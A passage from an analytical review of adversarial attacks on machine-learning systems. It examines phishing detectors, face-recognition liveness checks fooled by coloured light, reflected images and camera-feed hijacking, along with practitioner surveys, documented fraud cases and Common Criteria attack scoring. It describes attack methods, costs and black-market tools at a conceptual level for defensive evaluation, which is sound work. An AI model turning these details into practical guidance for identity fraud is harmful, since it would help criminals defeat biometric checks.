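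Their calculation resembles Goodfellow's, but it puts a price on each kind of error: $c_n$ for an ordinary one and $c_a$ for a successful attack. The ordinary model has accuracy $A$, the robust one has accuracy $A - z$, and attackers again supply a share $p$ of the inputs. If every attack fools the ordinary model, and the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs, the two models cost the same when

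$$p\,c_a\,(A - z) = (1-p)\,c_n\,z$$

The left side is the harm the robust model prevents by stopping attacks, and the right side is the harm it adds through extra ordinary errors. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to $z = pA$. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, the robust version is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. The formula leaves out the computation needed for training, which Raff and colleagues say can easily be 100 to 1,000 times as much for a robust model.

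The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the two errors are equally harmful. The table varies only this assumption.

| Cost of a successful attack, relative to an ordinary error | Accuracy the robust model can afford to lose |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.95 points |
| 10 times | 8.7 points |
| 100 times | 47.7 points |

For phishing, a ratio of 100 is quite plausible. Blocking a harmless page annoys someone for a minute, whereas a stolen password may let an attacker into a company's network. Raff and colleagues accept that one kind of error can do orders of magnitude more harm than the other, and that this can make a robust model worthwhile.

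Raff and colleagues' alternatives to a robust model include requiring users to register, adding human-written rules, and retraining often so that attacks stop working. Companies can also check a random sample of decisions by hand to estimate $p$. In one of the eight case studies, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face-recognition check, and obtained \$77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key, which would have made the face check much less important.

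They also describe a case where a robust model was one of the few good options. Researchers studied the antivirus product Cylance and found harmless strings of text that made it accept malicious files. The company sold the product to home users, so it could not stop attackers from getting a copy and studying it.

Phishing detectors also fit the general argument poorly, because a company cannot ask phishers to register before it examines their pages. Raff and colleagues themselves rate evasion by attackers with limited knowledge of the model as "realistic", and this is the only category in which they call a robust model an important defence. They base these ratings partly on their own judgement, and they also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others.

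### What attackers' behaviour can and cannot show

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument from attackers' behaviour to systems that detect network intruders. It cites the lack of evidence that any real intruder has used gradients, and concludes that most defences against gradient attacks take a lot of resources and bring little benefit.

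If attackers choose the cheapest method that works, their choice shows only which method is cheapest now. Suppose a blurry logo costs a phisher \$5, a computed perturbation costs \$500, and a successful page earns \$1,000. Every phisher will blur the logo. If detectors learn to handle blurry logos, computing a perturbation is still profitable, and some phishers will switch. If the page earned only \$100, they would give up instead. Phishers would blur logos in both cases until detectors improved, so predicting what they will do afterwards requires an estimate of what the harder attack would cost and earn.

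The evidence about gradients is also hard to interpret, because a finished web page does not show how somebody designed it. Despite titling their paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute them, and call for forensic methods that could determine whether they do.

Attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes, keep whichever works best and repeat. Although the changes are random, this is still a systematic search for an adversarial example. It generally takes more attempts than following a gradient, so it suits an attacker who can easily make many queries.

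Laboratory results also can't establish how well the harder attacks would work on real detectors. Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) note that most earlier studies attacked individual neural networks, although a phishing detector usually combines several networks with other checks.

The argument from behaviour is most useful for deciding what to fix first. When Ji and colleagues added newer logos to Phishpedia's stored collection, Phishpedia caught 88% of the phishing pages that imitated brands it knew, up from 74%, without any training against attacks. A company should probably do that before paying for a robust model. Raff and colleagues expect that as companies improve their ordinary security, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest option, and they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

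## Fooling face recognition with a coloured light

Unlike a phishing page, an attack on face recognition often doesn't have to convince a person. Someone who opens a bank account on a phone usually takes the selfie alone, and software decides whether to accept it. An attacker can therefore use a method that a guard would easily spot. In AdvColor, an attack designed by Cao and colleagues, the attacker shows the camera a printed photo of the victim under a coloured light.

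### Three checks on one face

The kind of system they attacked has three stages. A liveness check first decides whether the camera is looking at a living person or at a picture, mask or screen. A second check rejects images whose quality is too poor for a reliable comparison. The last stage, matching, turns the face into a list of numbers and compares it with the list stored for the account holder. Many matchers accept the face if the cosine similarity of the two lists is above a threshold $t$:

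$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} > t$$

Here $a$ comes from the new image and $b$ from the stored one. The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.

A printed photo of the victim has an advantage at the matching stage, because it really does show the victim's face. The liveness check is the main obstacle. (Some other attacks face the opposite problem. An attacker who wears specially patterned glasses is certainly alive, but has to make the matcher see somebody else.) The photo still has to pass all three stages, so its chance of success is

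$$P(\text{live}) \times P(\text{good quality} \mid \text{live}) \times P(\text{match} \mid \text{live, good quality})$$

A light that fools the liveness check is useless if it spoils the image for the other two.

### A search over three numbers

Three numbers are enough to describe the colour of a light, such as its amounts of red, green and blue. AdvColor searches for a combination that gets the photo accepted, using only the system's outputs. In the simplest model of lighting, the new brightness of pixel $i$ in colour $k$ is

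$$x'_{i,k} = \ell_k \, x_{i,k}$$

where $x_{i,k}$ is its brightness under white light and $\ell_k$ is the share of that colour the lamp supplies. Real lamps, paper and cameras are messier than this. But the formula shows why the attack ignores norm limits. A lamp with half the usual blue would change a blue value of 200 to 100, which is more than 12 times the common limit of 8 out of 255.

The search is much easier because a colour has only three numbers to adjust. A black-box attacker can find out which way to move by changing one number at a time and watching the model's score. This takes four queries for a colour, one for the starting point and one for each number, compared with 37,633 for the pixels of a 112 by 112 colour photograph. Practical attacks on pixels use shortcuts to avoid most of those queries, but they still have far more possibilities to explore.

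A coloured lamp gives the attacker much less control than a pattern of pixels. With pixels, the attacker can target the eyes or the edge of the nose. A lamp changes the whole picture in much the same way, so for some photos and some models there may be no colour that works.

### Queries in simulation

In the simulations, the simplest version of AdvColor needed far fewer queries than the rival methods that always succeeded.

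| Attack | Average queries |
|---|---|
| AdvColor, simplest version | 34 |
| Rival methods that always succeeded | 189 to 1,589 |
| AdvColor, version built for physical conditions | 24,315 |

The last row matters most for a real attack. A colour that works on one digital picture may fail when the camera or the room changes, and finding one that works despite such changes takes more queries. The physical version needed about 700 times as many queries as the simplest one. That is more than the 10,000 at which Cao and colleagues stopped the rival methods, and within their usual range for restricted black-box attacks. The low figure of 34 is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to prepare an attack with a real lamp.

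The comparison is also complicated because the rival methods were designed to work within a norm limit, and Cao and colleagues enlarged the limits for the test. This helped the rivals in one respect, since a looser limit gives the attacker more ways to succeed and should reduce the number of queries. Holding the rivals to 8 out of 255 while AdvColor recoloured the whole face would have been much less fair.

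A method designed to find small changes may be poor at finding large ones. With the limits relaxed, a more natural comparison would be with other attacks that don't try to be subtle, including trying colours at random. The reported comparison supports the claim that searching three numbers takes fewer queries than searching thousands, but it doesn't show that AdvColor takes the least effort of any visible attack. The figures for the other attacks also leave out the work of making a digital pattern survive printing and photography.

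### Photographs under a real lamp

Cao and colleagues then tried the attack with printed photos and a real light. Without the colour, 7% of the photos passed the liveness check. With it, 96% passed in the best set-up, and 88% got through the whole system. So about 92% of the photos that passed the liveness check also passed the other two stages, which fits the idea that a picture of the right person easily passes matching.

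The increase from 7% to 96% is strong evidence that the light worked against that liveness model. But the 96% comes from the best set-up, and an attacker who doesn't know the right arrangement in advance should expect to do worse.

The light and tripod cost less than \$38, not counting the 24,315 queries and the skill needed to run the search. The attacker also needs a usable photo of the victim, and perhaps the victim's phone or account details.

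An earlier paper, *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), describes projecting computed patterns of light onto a face to impersonate someone or avoid recognition. The attacks worked on two open-source systems with full access and on one commercial system without it, but the researchers did not systematically test how success varied between environments. A plain colour should be easier to reproduce than a projected pattern, because it doesn't have to line up with the features of a face.

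The lamp is conspicuous, so a guard at a border gate would probably stop the attack, but nobody is watching a customer at home.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

The 24,315 queries and the \$38 lamp are different kinds of cost. The attacker pays for the queries while finding a colour that works. Repeating the attack needs the lamp, a photo of the next victim and a few minutes. If finding the colour costs $F$, each attempt costs $r$, and a share $s$ of attempts succeed, the average cost of a success over $n$ attempts is

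$$\frac{F/n + r}{s}$$

Cao and colleagues found that one colour could work on different photos, so $n$ can be large. Spread over a thousand photos, the search comes to about 24 queries per photo. An attack that needed 189 new queries for every photo would have used more in total by the 129th. AdvColor is therefore much closer to a universal attack than one would expect from its query count, although someone still has to spend time in front of a camera for each use.

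The colours worked less well on a second model, with a success rate of 31.6%. Reusing them could still save the attacker work. If every attempt were independent, the attacker would need about three attempts on average to succeed, compared with thousands of queries for a new search. But the failures may all come from photos or conditions that would fail again, and a bank might lock the account after the second failure.

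The answer also depends on whether the attacker can run the search. A live banking app is unlikely to allow 24,315 failed log-ins. Even the 34-query version could produce 33 rejections before it succeeded, and Debenedetti and colleagues argue that researchers should count such flagged queries separately. The attacker therefore needs a copy of the model, a substitute for it, or access to a service that doesn't penalise failed attempts.

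One skilled person could also do the search and sell the result to others, who would pay only for the lamp, the photo and whatever the seller charged. An attack that is cheap to repeat is therefore worrying even if most criminals could not have found it themselves. However, changing the model may make a purchased colour worthless, and someone would then have to search again.

Limits on failed attempts would stop an attacker from testing thousands of colours on a live account, but they would not stop an attacker from using a colour that somebody found elsewhere and that works the first time.

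A newer optical attack needs almost no search. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) used a sheet of glass to reflect a picture of the victim's face from a tablet, so that the camera recorded it on top of the attacker's face. Theatres used the same trick, called Pepper's ghost, in the nineteenth century. The attacker doesn't have to compute a pattern for each victim. Instead of finding three numbers, the attacker mainly adjusts one, the brightness of the reflection compared with the real face.

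| Attack | Finding it | Repeating it on another victim |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes computed for one photo | 189 to 1,589 queries in simulation | A new search |
| AdvColor, physical version | 24,315 queries in simulation | Another printed photo under the same light |
| Ghost Attack | Adjusting the brightness | Another photo on the tablet |

Fitzsimmons and Czajka report high rates of impersonation on five open-source matchers, and say the attack also evaded three liveness models. Their experiment is a weak test of the second claim. They used photographs of faces on a laptop screen instead of live attackers, and the liveness models accepted more than 93% of those photographs as real people under normal conditions. Since the models already failed to reject most faces on a screen, getting them to accept one with a reflection added proves little. Fitzsimmons and Czajka say that experiments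 with people would not change their main conclusions, but they have not run any.

### Two commercial systems

Cao and colleagues tested two companies' commercial systems without the search, using 500 photos under randomly chosen colours. One system passed 53 of the photos (10.6%), and the other passed 16 (3.2%).

These rates would be high enough to interest a criminal, who would need no knowledge of machine learning. If attempts were independent, five tries would produce at least one success about 43% of the time on the first system and 15% on the second. But some photos may fail under every colour, in which case retrying them would help much less.

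A sample of 500 photos is large enough to rule out chance as the explanation. If the photos are independent, the plausible range given sampling error is about 8% to 14% for the first system and 2% to 5% for the second. Both systems accepted some photos that they should have rejected.

The sample doesn't show that the colours caused those mistakes, because Cao and colleagues report no comparison under plain light. In their physical test, 7% of photos passed without any colour. At that rate, 35 of the 500 photos here would have passed under plain light, so random colours would have helped the attacker on one system and hurt on the other. If neither system accepted any photo under plain light, colour would explain every success. The researchers could have settled the question by testing the same 500 photos under white light and counting how many passed only with colour and how many passed only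 without it.

A pass rate is also hard to judge without knowing how many real people the system rejects. A company can stop more attacks by making its liveness check stricter, but the stricter check also rejects more customers. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, therefore measured both errors for 82 liveness algorithms at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. With each algorithm set to reject 1% of genuine images, four detected all the photos that people held up on paper or on a screen.

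Those pictures often showed the edge of the paper or the person's hands. When the researchers zoomed in to remove these clues, every algorithm made more errors, and the best one missed 0.5% of the attacks. Cao and colleagues' 3.2% is well above that best result for ordinary photos, but the colour, the framing or a weaker product could explain the difference.

Products differ a great deal. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers a test for the US Department of Homeland Security that included 12 passive systems, which judge an image without asking the user to do anything. Only one of the 12 met the required limit on missed attacks, missing 1.7%. One system that asks the user to act missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users. With this much variation, a buyer could not use results from two unnamed companies to predict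 how another product would do.

The commercial test shows that an attacker can sometimes get a photo accepted without a computed colour. The 88% success rate comes from a separate, less realistic experiment with a chosen colour and a favourable set-up, so it does not measure the risk to commercial systems.

### Defending against colours without rejecting customers

A defender might train the liveness model on coloured photos. Cao and colleagues examined this form of adversarial training, called ColorAT, along with ten defences.

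The attack's simplicity should help the defender. With ten levels each of red, green and blue, there are only 1,000 combinations, so a developer could test every one on a sample of photos. Nobody could test every possible change to 37,632 pixel values. A system that passed the colour test might still be fooled by a projected pattern or a reflection.

The other difficulty is that real customers also take selfies in odd lighting. A system that rejected every face with a strong colour cast might stop AdvColor, but it would also reject people sitting beside a neon sign or a bright television. A useful defence has to distinguish a printed photo under coloured light from a real face under the same light. Its results therefore need to include both the share of these photos that still pass and the share of real people it rejects under the same lights.

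Even dim light causes problems for commercial products. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine passive liveness systems on 634 volunteers with three models of phone. The companies had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. Howard and colleagues checked whether each system rejected fewer than 3% of them on every phone.

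| Conditions | Systems below 3% on every phone |
|---|---|
| Office lighting, with staff guiding the user | 7 of 9 |
| Automatic capture, with similar brightness and no staff | 4 of 9 |
| Low light, with staff guiding the user | 1 of 9 |

One system rejected almost nobody in office lighting, but in low light it rejected 66% of people on one phone. A statistical model estimates that low light multiplies the odds of a wrongful rejection by about four. For a typical system, this would raise the wrongful rejection rate from 1.4% to 5.4%.

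The experiment shows that liveness checks can depend heavily on lighting even when the person is genuine. A company that made such a check stricter to stop coloured photos could reject many more of its customers. The experiment used dim light rather than coloured light and included no attacks, so it doesn't measure resistance to AdvColor.

A bank could instead use checks that are hard to pass with a sheet of paper. Ngan and colleagues list infrared light, sensors that measure distance, flashing lights and requests to blink or turn the head, none of which their test covered. A printed photo is flat under light of any colour, so a distance sensor would address the problem more directly than retraining a model on coloured images. But the bank doesn't choose its customers' phones, and it can't use this check on a phone without a distance sensor.

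## A survey of industry staff on which attacks threaten them

Cao and colleagues surveyed some people who work with commercial face recognition. They suspected that these staff would rank a coloured lamp higher as a threat than a researcher who judges attacks by their invisibility would. Cao and colleagues use the answers to argue that visible but accessible attacks threaten commercial systems more than invisible ones do, and they propose three measures to replace invisibility.

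### What the respondents said

Cao and colleagues recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them \$20 each. They asked respondents to compare restricted attacks, which keep the changes to a picture under a norm limit, with unrestricted ones. Respondents also rated AdvColor, the researchers' own coloured-light attack, among others.

| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted attacks are more harmful | 78% |
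| Unrestricted attacks are easier to carry out | 98% |
| Low equipment cost is a main factor | 100% |
| Simple equipment is a main factor | over 90% |
| Ease of mass production is a main factor | over 90% |
| Restricted attacks should still be taken seriously | more than half |

Of the respondents, 98% thought unrestricted attacks were easier, but only 78% thought they were more harmful. At least a fifth therefore thought these attacks were easier but did not think they were more harmful.

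The last row makes it harder to use the survey as an argument against research on small changes. 78% considered unrestricted attacks more harmful, and more than half still took restricted ones seriously. At least 28% must therefore have seen restricted attacks as the lesser threat without dismissing them.

### Forty people or fifty

Cao and colleagues report 40 respondents in their main text, but the counts in an appendix table add up to 50. The percentages, 78% and 98%, are consistent with both totals. They are exactly 39 and 49 people out of 50, but 31 and 39 people out of 40 are 77.5% and 97.5%, which round up to the same figures. The table is therefore better evidence for 50 than the percentages are.

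Whether the survey had 50 respondents or 40 has little effect on sampling error. If the respondents were a random sample, the plausible range around the 78% would be about 65% to 87% with 50 people and 63% to 88% with 40, so a clear majority would have considered unrestricted attacks more harmful in either case. The discrepancy matters more as a sign of how carefully the researchers reported the survey. If they left ten people out of some results, for instance, readers would need to know why, because dropping people who gave careless or unusual answers can make the rest look more unanimous.

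A second discrepancy affects the part of the survey closest to evidence of real attacks. About half of the respondents reported that customers had experienced problems. Cao and colleagues describe these as problems with perceptible attacks in the main text, but as problems with adversarial attacks in the appendix. If respondents answered the broader question, their customers' problems could have included imperceptible attacks, and the answers would not show which kind is more common.

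Cao and colleagues also report a "negative correlation" between the traditional measure of threat and the respondents' judgement, but they give no coefficient. A correlation coefficient runs from −1, where one quantity always falls as the other rises, to 1, where they always rise together. Without the coefficient, readers can't tell how strong the relationship is.

The number of attacks in the comparison matters too. If people ranked only six attacks, a rank correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.89 to pass the usual significance test. Surveying more people would make each attack's average rating more precise but still leave only six attacks to compare.

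### Who answered, and who asked

Unless researchers check, people on Mechanical Turk can claim industry experience they don't have, and \$20 is enough to tempt some of them to exaggerate. Even real experience might not have prepared respondents to judge the attacks. Hyrum Anderson, then at Microsoft, described his team's tests of the company's machine-learning systems in a 2021 talk, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, and reported that awareness of weaknesses in these models was low outside security products. Someone who maintains a face-recognition service may never have had to think about how an attacker would compute a perturbation, so a short description in a questionnaire could strongly influence their answer.

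Including the researchers' own attack, AdvColor, on the list is therefore a problem. A description of a cheap lamp and a printed photo is likely to prompt people to mention low equipment cost, and all of them did. Cao and colleagues could have tested for this by giving half of the respondents a list without AdvColor, or by having someone with no stake in the result write the descriptions.

Three of the seven researchers work at Ping An Technology, part of a large Chinese financial group, so the team probably understood better than most academics how companies use face recognition. But the company's view of its own risks may have shaped the questions, which is a reason to want a survey by somebody else.

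Even with perfect answers, the survey could only measure what people in the industry worry about, not how often each kind of attack happens. A respondent who has seen ten printed photos and no computed perturbations might reasonably consider printed photos the greater threat. But staff can't see an invisible attack when they look through selfies, so they are less likely to remember the ones that succeed. The survey may still help to predict what companies will pay to defend against.

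### Three measures in place of invisibility

The three measures are weak professionalism, ease of mastery and ease of operation. "Weak professionalism" means that an attack needs little expertise. Ease of mastery is how easily people can learn the attack. Ease of operation is how easily they can carry it out, which Cao and colleagues take to include cost and mass production.

These measures describe what the attacker has to do, which a norm leaves out, and in this respect the proposal is a clear improvement.

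The first two measures overlap, however. A good set of instructions reduces both the expertise an attack needs and the time it takes to learn, so anyone who added up the scores would count the same advantage twice. The third has the opposite problem of combining things that can conflict, because a method that is expensive to set up may also be the cheapest way to make thousands of copies. A single rating for ease of operation would conceal this, although it decides which method suits a criminal with ten targets and which suits one with ten thousand. (Security certification has older scales that score expertise, equipment and time separately.)

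The ratings also depend on whether the attacker invented the attack or bought the finished tool. AdvColor, for example, is easy to use only after someone has found a colour that works.

A more serious omission is that none of the three measures includes the chance of success or the harm done. The total harm from one kind of attack is roughly

$$H = N \times s \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $s$ is the share that succeed and $h$ is the average harm from a success. Ease mainly affects $N$. Suppose that criminals try an easy attack 1,000 times, succeed 1% of the time and cause \$100 of harm on each success. The total is \$1,000. A harder attack that they try only 50 times, with an 80% success rate and \$5,000 of harm each time, would cause \$200,000 of harm.

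The coloured lamp illustrates the problem. Holding up a printed photo without a lamp takes less expertise, practice and equipment, so it should score at least as well on all three measures. Yet in the physical tests, a plain photo passed the liveness check far less often. The three measures alone would give no reason to prefer the lamp attack that Cao and colleagues developed over the plain photo attack it improved on.

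The survey asked about harm, so the researchers evidently considered it important. They could have kept accessibility as one part of a larger assessment that included the results of their own experiments. Their proposal covers only how many people could attempt an attack, so the rest of the risk would have to be assessed with other measures.

### What outsiders can do to real systems

The difficulty of an attack also depends on what access the target allows. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 people who work with AI about the systems they help to build. Respondents reported whether an outsider could obtain the model, submit inputs to it or see its outputs. They could answer from knowledge of their own projects, without having to judge which attacks were most dangerous.

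Grosse and colleagues tested the questionnaire on ten people, then recruited respondents through social media, professional chat groups and personal contacts between April and July 2023. They did not pay respondents, so that nobody would take part for the money. Slightly more than half of the respondents had models in production, and 201 answered every question.

Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both submit inputs and get hold of the model, which is what a white-box attacker needs. A larger share, 34.6%, reported that outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could also get the model. Black-box attacks are therefore possible on far more of these systems, but most such attacks require queries. The table compares the number of queries outsiders could make over a model's whole lifetime with the number that 11 published black-box attacks need.

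| Queries | Share of practitioners allowing this many | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | not applicable |
| No answer | 19.1% | not applicable |

Researchers had concentrated on attacks needing 100 to 1,000 queries, but few practitioners set a limit in that range. Most allowed no queries, a handful, or an unlimited number. Grosse and colleagues therefore recommend work on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries, or none. They warn against relying on unlimited queries when assessing a threat, because a company can easily introduce a limit.

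The same figures make some visible attacks look less accessible. If the attacker had to search on the target itself, the physical version of AdvColor, which takes 24,315 queries, would fit within the limits of 17% to 24% of these systems. The simplest version, which takes 34 queries, would fit within the limits of 29% to 44%. The ranges are wide because the survey used broad bands. In these cases, the need to search keeps the attacker out, whether the result is faint or easy to see.

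Grosse and colleagues' table also suggests that restricted attacks may take fewer queries than Cao and colleagues estimate. Most of the black-box attacks in the table needed no more than a thousand queries, while Cao and colleagues' usual range starts at ten thousand. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Grosse and colleagues used the smallest number that an earlier review had recorded for each attack, and combined attacks that must produce a particular wrong answer with easier ones that can produce any error. Still, a survey that contrasts easy visible attacks with laborious invisible ones should specify which invisible attacks are meant.

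Many of the systems don't process large photographs. Just over half of the practitioners worked with between 10 and 1,000 input values per example, far fewer than a typical photograph contains. Some of these inputs may be tiny pictures, but others have no visual form for a person to inspect. Grosse and colleagues still call for more research on stealth that considers automated detection as well as human perception.

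Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers spread evenly around 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the answers contained too little information to analyse, and discarded them along with the answers to three other questions that used similar scales. The answers in Cao and colleagues' survey were close to unanimous, so respondents there weren't simply guessing around the middle. But people who build AI systems for a living apparently found it hard to judge how visible an attack on their own product would be, and rating unfamiliar attacks on other people's products should be at least as hard.

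Grosse and colleagues also found no association between knowledge of AI security and stricter access. They tested 56 pairs of factors, such as company size and the number of queries allowed, and required strong evidence for each to avoid mistaking chance for a pattern. They found four relationships, all involving how much data companies took from public sources, and the strongest had a coefficient of −0.34. Companies may set access according to what the product has to do, regardless of what their staff believe about attacks.

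The survey is limited because its answers are self-reported, its respondents were mostly in Europe and North America, and attackers may gain access in ways the staff don't know about. Grosse and colleagues estimate a margin of error of about 6 points. Only 13 respondents (4.8%) worked in finance and insurance, so the results are a poor guide to face checks at banks. A bank that opens accounts by phone has to accept selfies from strangers, so almost every system in that business allows at least one query. The important limit is how many failed attempts the system tolerates.

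### A tax fraud that bypassed the camera

Recorded crime is a better check on the respondents' ranking than more opinions. One example is the Chinese tax fraud that Raff and colleagues used as a case study. It began in Shanghai in 2018 and appears in ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, a criminal group bought other people's personal details and high-definition photographs on an online black market. It used an app to turn the photographs into videos of the faces nodding, blinking and opening their mouths. The group passed a government tax platform's identity check by feeding it these videos in place of the phone's camera picture, and used a shell company to issue fake invoices.

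Nobody at the tax office was watching the videos, so it didn't matter how they would have looked to a person. The fraudsters also needed little expertise in machine learning. *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the steps recorded in ATLAS, lists the photographs, phones and software as things they bought or obtained. This fits the respondents' emphasis on simple equipment and their view that the most worrying attacks are easy to carry out.

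AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, classifies the case as an adversarial example, which fits the broad definition of the term but not the narrower one common in research. Apruzzese and colleagues found no adversarial examples in a different catalogue of incidents, but counting cases like this one could change that result even if criminals' behavior stayed the same.

Reports of the fraud's size also measure different things. The prosecutors valued the fake invoices at 500 million yuan, or \$76.2 million. AVID's summary describes \$77 million that the pair "fraudulently" collected, while MITRE describes losses of over \$77 million. But an invoice's face value is different from both what the seller earns and what the tax authority loses. If clients had paid 2% of face value, a rate invented here for illustration, the group would have earned 10 million yuan, or about \$1.5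 million. That would fit the South China Morning Post's description of a scheme that made "millions of yuan" much better than \$77 million does. Raff and colleagues used the larger figure, so their estimate of the damage may be far too high.

### What criminals pay for

Wang (2023), in *The Living Dead Hacking Mobile Face Recognition SDK*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, gives prices for the tools used in this kind of fraud. A set of identity photographs cost \$5. Software with tutorial videos cost \$300, and a specially prepared phone cost \$250. For $n$ victims, the average cost of materials is therefore

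$$\frac{550}{n} + 5$$

Wang also mentions two young men who got past the face check at a local bank in China in 2019 and created 76 fake accounts. At Wang's prices, which aren't what the two men actually paid, the materials for 76 accounts would cost \$930, or about \$12 each. With a thousand victims, the cost of the tools would be spread so widely that the total would fall to \$5.55 each, nearly all of it for the photographs.

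BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* describes another Chinese case in which photographs were for sale. They sold for 15 to 20 yuan at one point in the chain and 50 to 100 yuan at another. The buyers used them to make the same sort of moving faces. The article is undated and thinly sourced, but its account is consistent with a market in which one group collects the pictures and another commits the fraud.

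Every respondent in Cao and colleagues' survey named low equipment cost as a main factor, yet the black-market kit costs \$550, more than 14 times as much as the \$38 lamp used in their AdvColor attack. AdvColor didn't appear until 2024, so criminals weren't choosing between the two, but they could have used printed photos, which cost almost nothing. The price of equipment matters mainly to people who plan to use it once or twice. For someone planning dozens of accounts, a kit that reliably passes the liveness check is a better purchase than a printed photo that usually fails.

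The tutorials let attackers buy expertise. A newcomer who pays \$300 for software and lessons doesn't have to understand why the method works, which supports Cao and colleagues' case for measuring the skill an attack needs. The relevant skill is the customer's, and the attack's cost should include the price of the lessons.

The harm the kit does depends on where the criminal uses it. Wang lists face checks for opening bank accounts, verifying players' ages in games and confirming profiles in dating apps. The same video of the same victim might let a teenager get past a game's age check or let a gang open an account for laundering money. An attack therefore has no single level of harm for a survey to measure, and respondents who rate one as "more harmful" must have a particular use in mind.

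These cases are a biased sample because they include only criminals who were caught and written about. The tax fraud had been running since 2018, and Wang dates the prosecution to 2020. A fraudster who used faint computed changes might still be undetected, or might be on record for using stolen identities with no mention of the method. The cases confirm that an attack can support a large fraud without being designed to be invisible, but not that such attacks outnumber invisible ones. Establishing that would take counts of attempts, successes and losses by method from companies that run face checks.

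The method remained a concern years after the Shanghai fraud. In *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, Mitchell (2025) reports that ATLAS published another case in which testers passed remote identity checks with widely available face-swapping tools and virtual camera software. The testers worked for iProov, a biometric company with a commercial interest in the problem. They carried out the attack in a test environment and no one lost money, but it is evidence that the tools can work.

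A coloured lamp and a false camera feed also require different defences. Training a liveness model on oddly lit photographs might protect against the lamp, but it would not verify that a picture came from the phone's camera. That check is a matter of ordinary software security. Anderson similarly found at Microsoft that access controls and permissions were still the most important protection for systems that use machine learning.

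## Scoring attacks by time, skill and equipment

Laboratories that certify security products were scoring attacks by effort years before Cao and colleagues proposed replacing invisibility with expertise, ease of learning and ease of operation. They need such a score because someone with enough time and money can break nearly any product. If testers break into a smart card, the laboratory has to decide whether the people the card should keep out could carry out the same attack.

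Attack potential is a long-established score from the Common Criteria, an international system for certifying security products. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) explains how to calculate the score. According to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a guide by the testing company atsec, this edition shares its content with the international standard ISO/IEC 18045, which had an earlier edition in 2008.

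### Five factors and a total

Evaluators rate an attack on five factors and add up the points. The total covers everything from finding the weakness to carrying out a successful attack.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six, 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
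| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack is impossible) |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

A proficient attacker knows how the type of product under attack behaves, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and can develop new attacks. Companies share restricted information under confidentiality agreements, but only a few people know critical information. Specialised equipment takes some effort to buy, or to write if it is software, and bespoke equipment may have to be made to order.

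The window of opportunity is how much access to the product an attacker needs. Access counts as easy if the attack needs less than a day with the product and fewer than ten copies of it, and as difficult if the attack needs at least a month or at least a hundred copies.

Visibility has no column of its own, but it can affect the window of opportunity. Long access makes discovery more likely, and an evaluator can rule out an attack if regular patrols would interrupt it. Visibility here means the chance that somebody catches the attacker, regardless of how much the image changes. AdvColor's bright lamp would add no points in a customer's living room, but could make the attack impossible at a staffed border gate.

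An attack's total score determines which certificates the product can still get. There are five levels of resistance, and one successful attack is enough to fail a product.

| Total points | Attack potential required | Levels the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | None |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
| 20 to 24 | High | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

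For example, a product that falls to a 21-point attack cannot get a level 5 certificate, but it can still get level 4.

The method includes a worked example about guessing a pass number of four to six digits, where every digit must be different and simple sequences are banned. In the worst case the user chooses only four digits. An attacker who stays below the limit that locks the terminal can try one number a minute, so the average number of minutes needed is

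$$\frac{10 \cdot 9 \cdot 8 \cdot 7 - 14}{2} = 2{,}513$$

or about 42 hours. The published score is 1 point, for a layman with standard equipment, no inside knowledge and "easy" access.

That total doesn't match the method's table, which gives 1 point for a search lasting more than a day and 1 for easy access, for a total of 2. Access also has to take less than a day to count as easy, so 42 hours at a terminal should probably count as moderate access, which would raise the total to 5. The product fails under all three totals, so the discrepancy doesn't change the result here. But if the official example can produce three totals, two laboratories could easily disagree about a harder case, and near a boundary that would decide whether a product passes.

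### Fake faces sorted by effort

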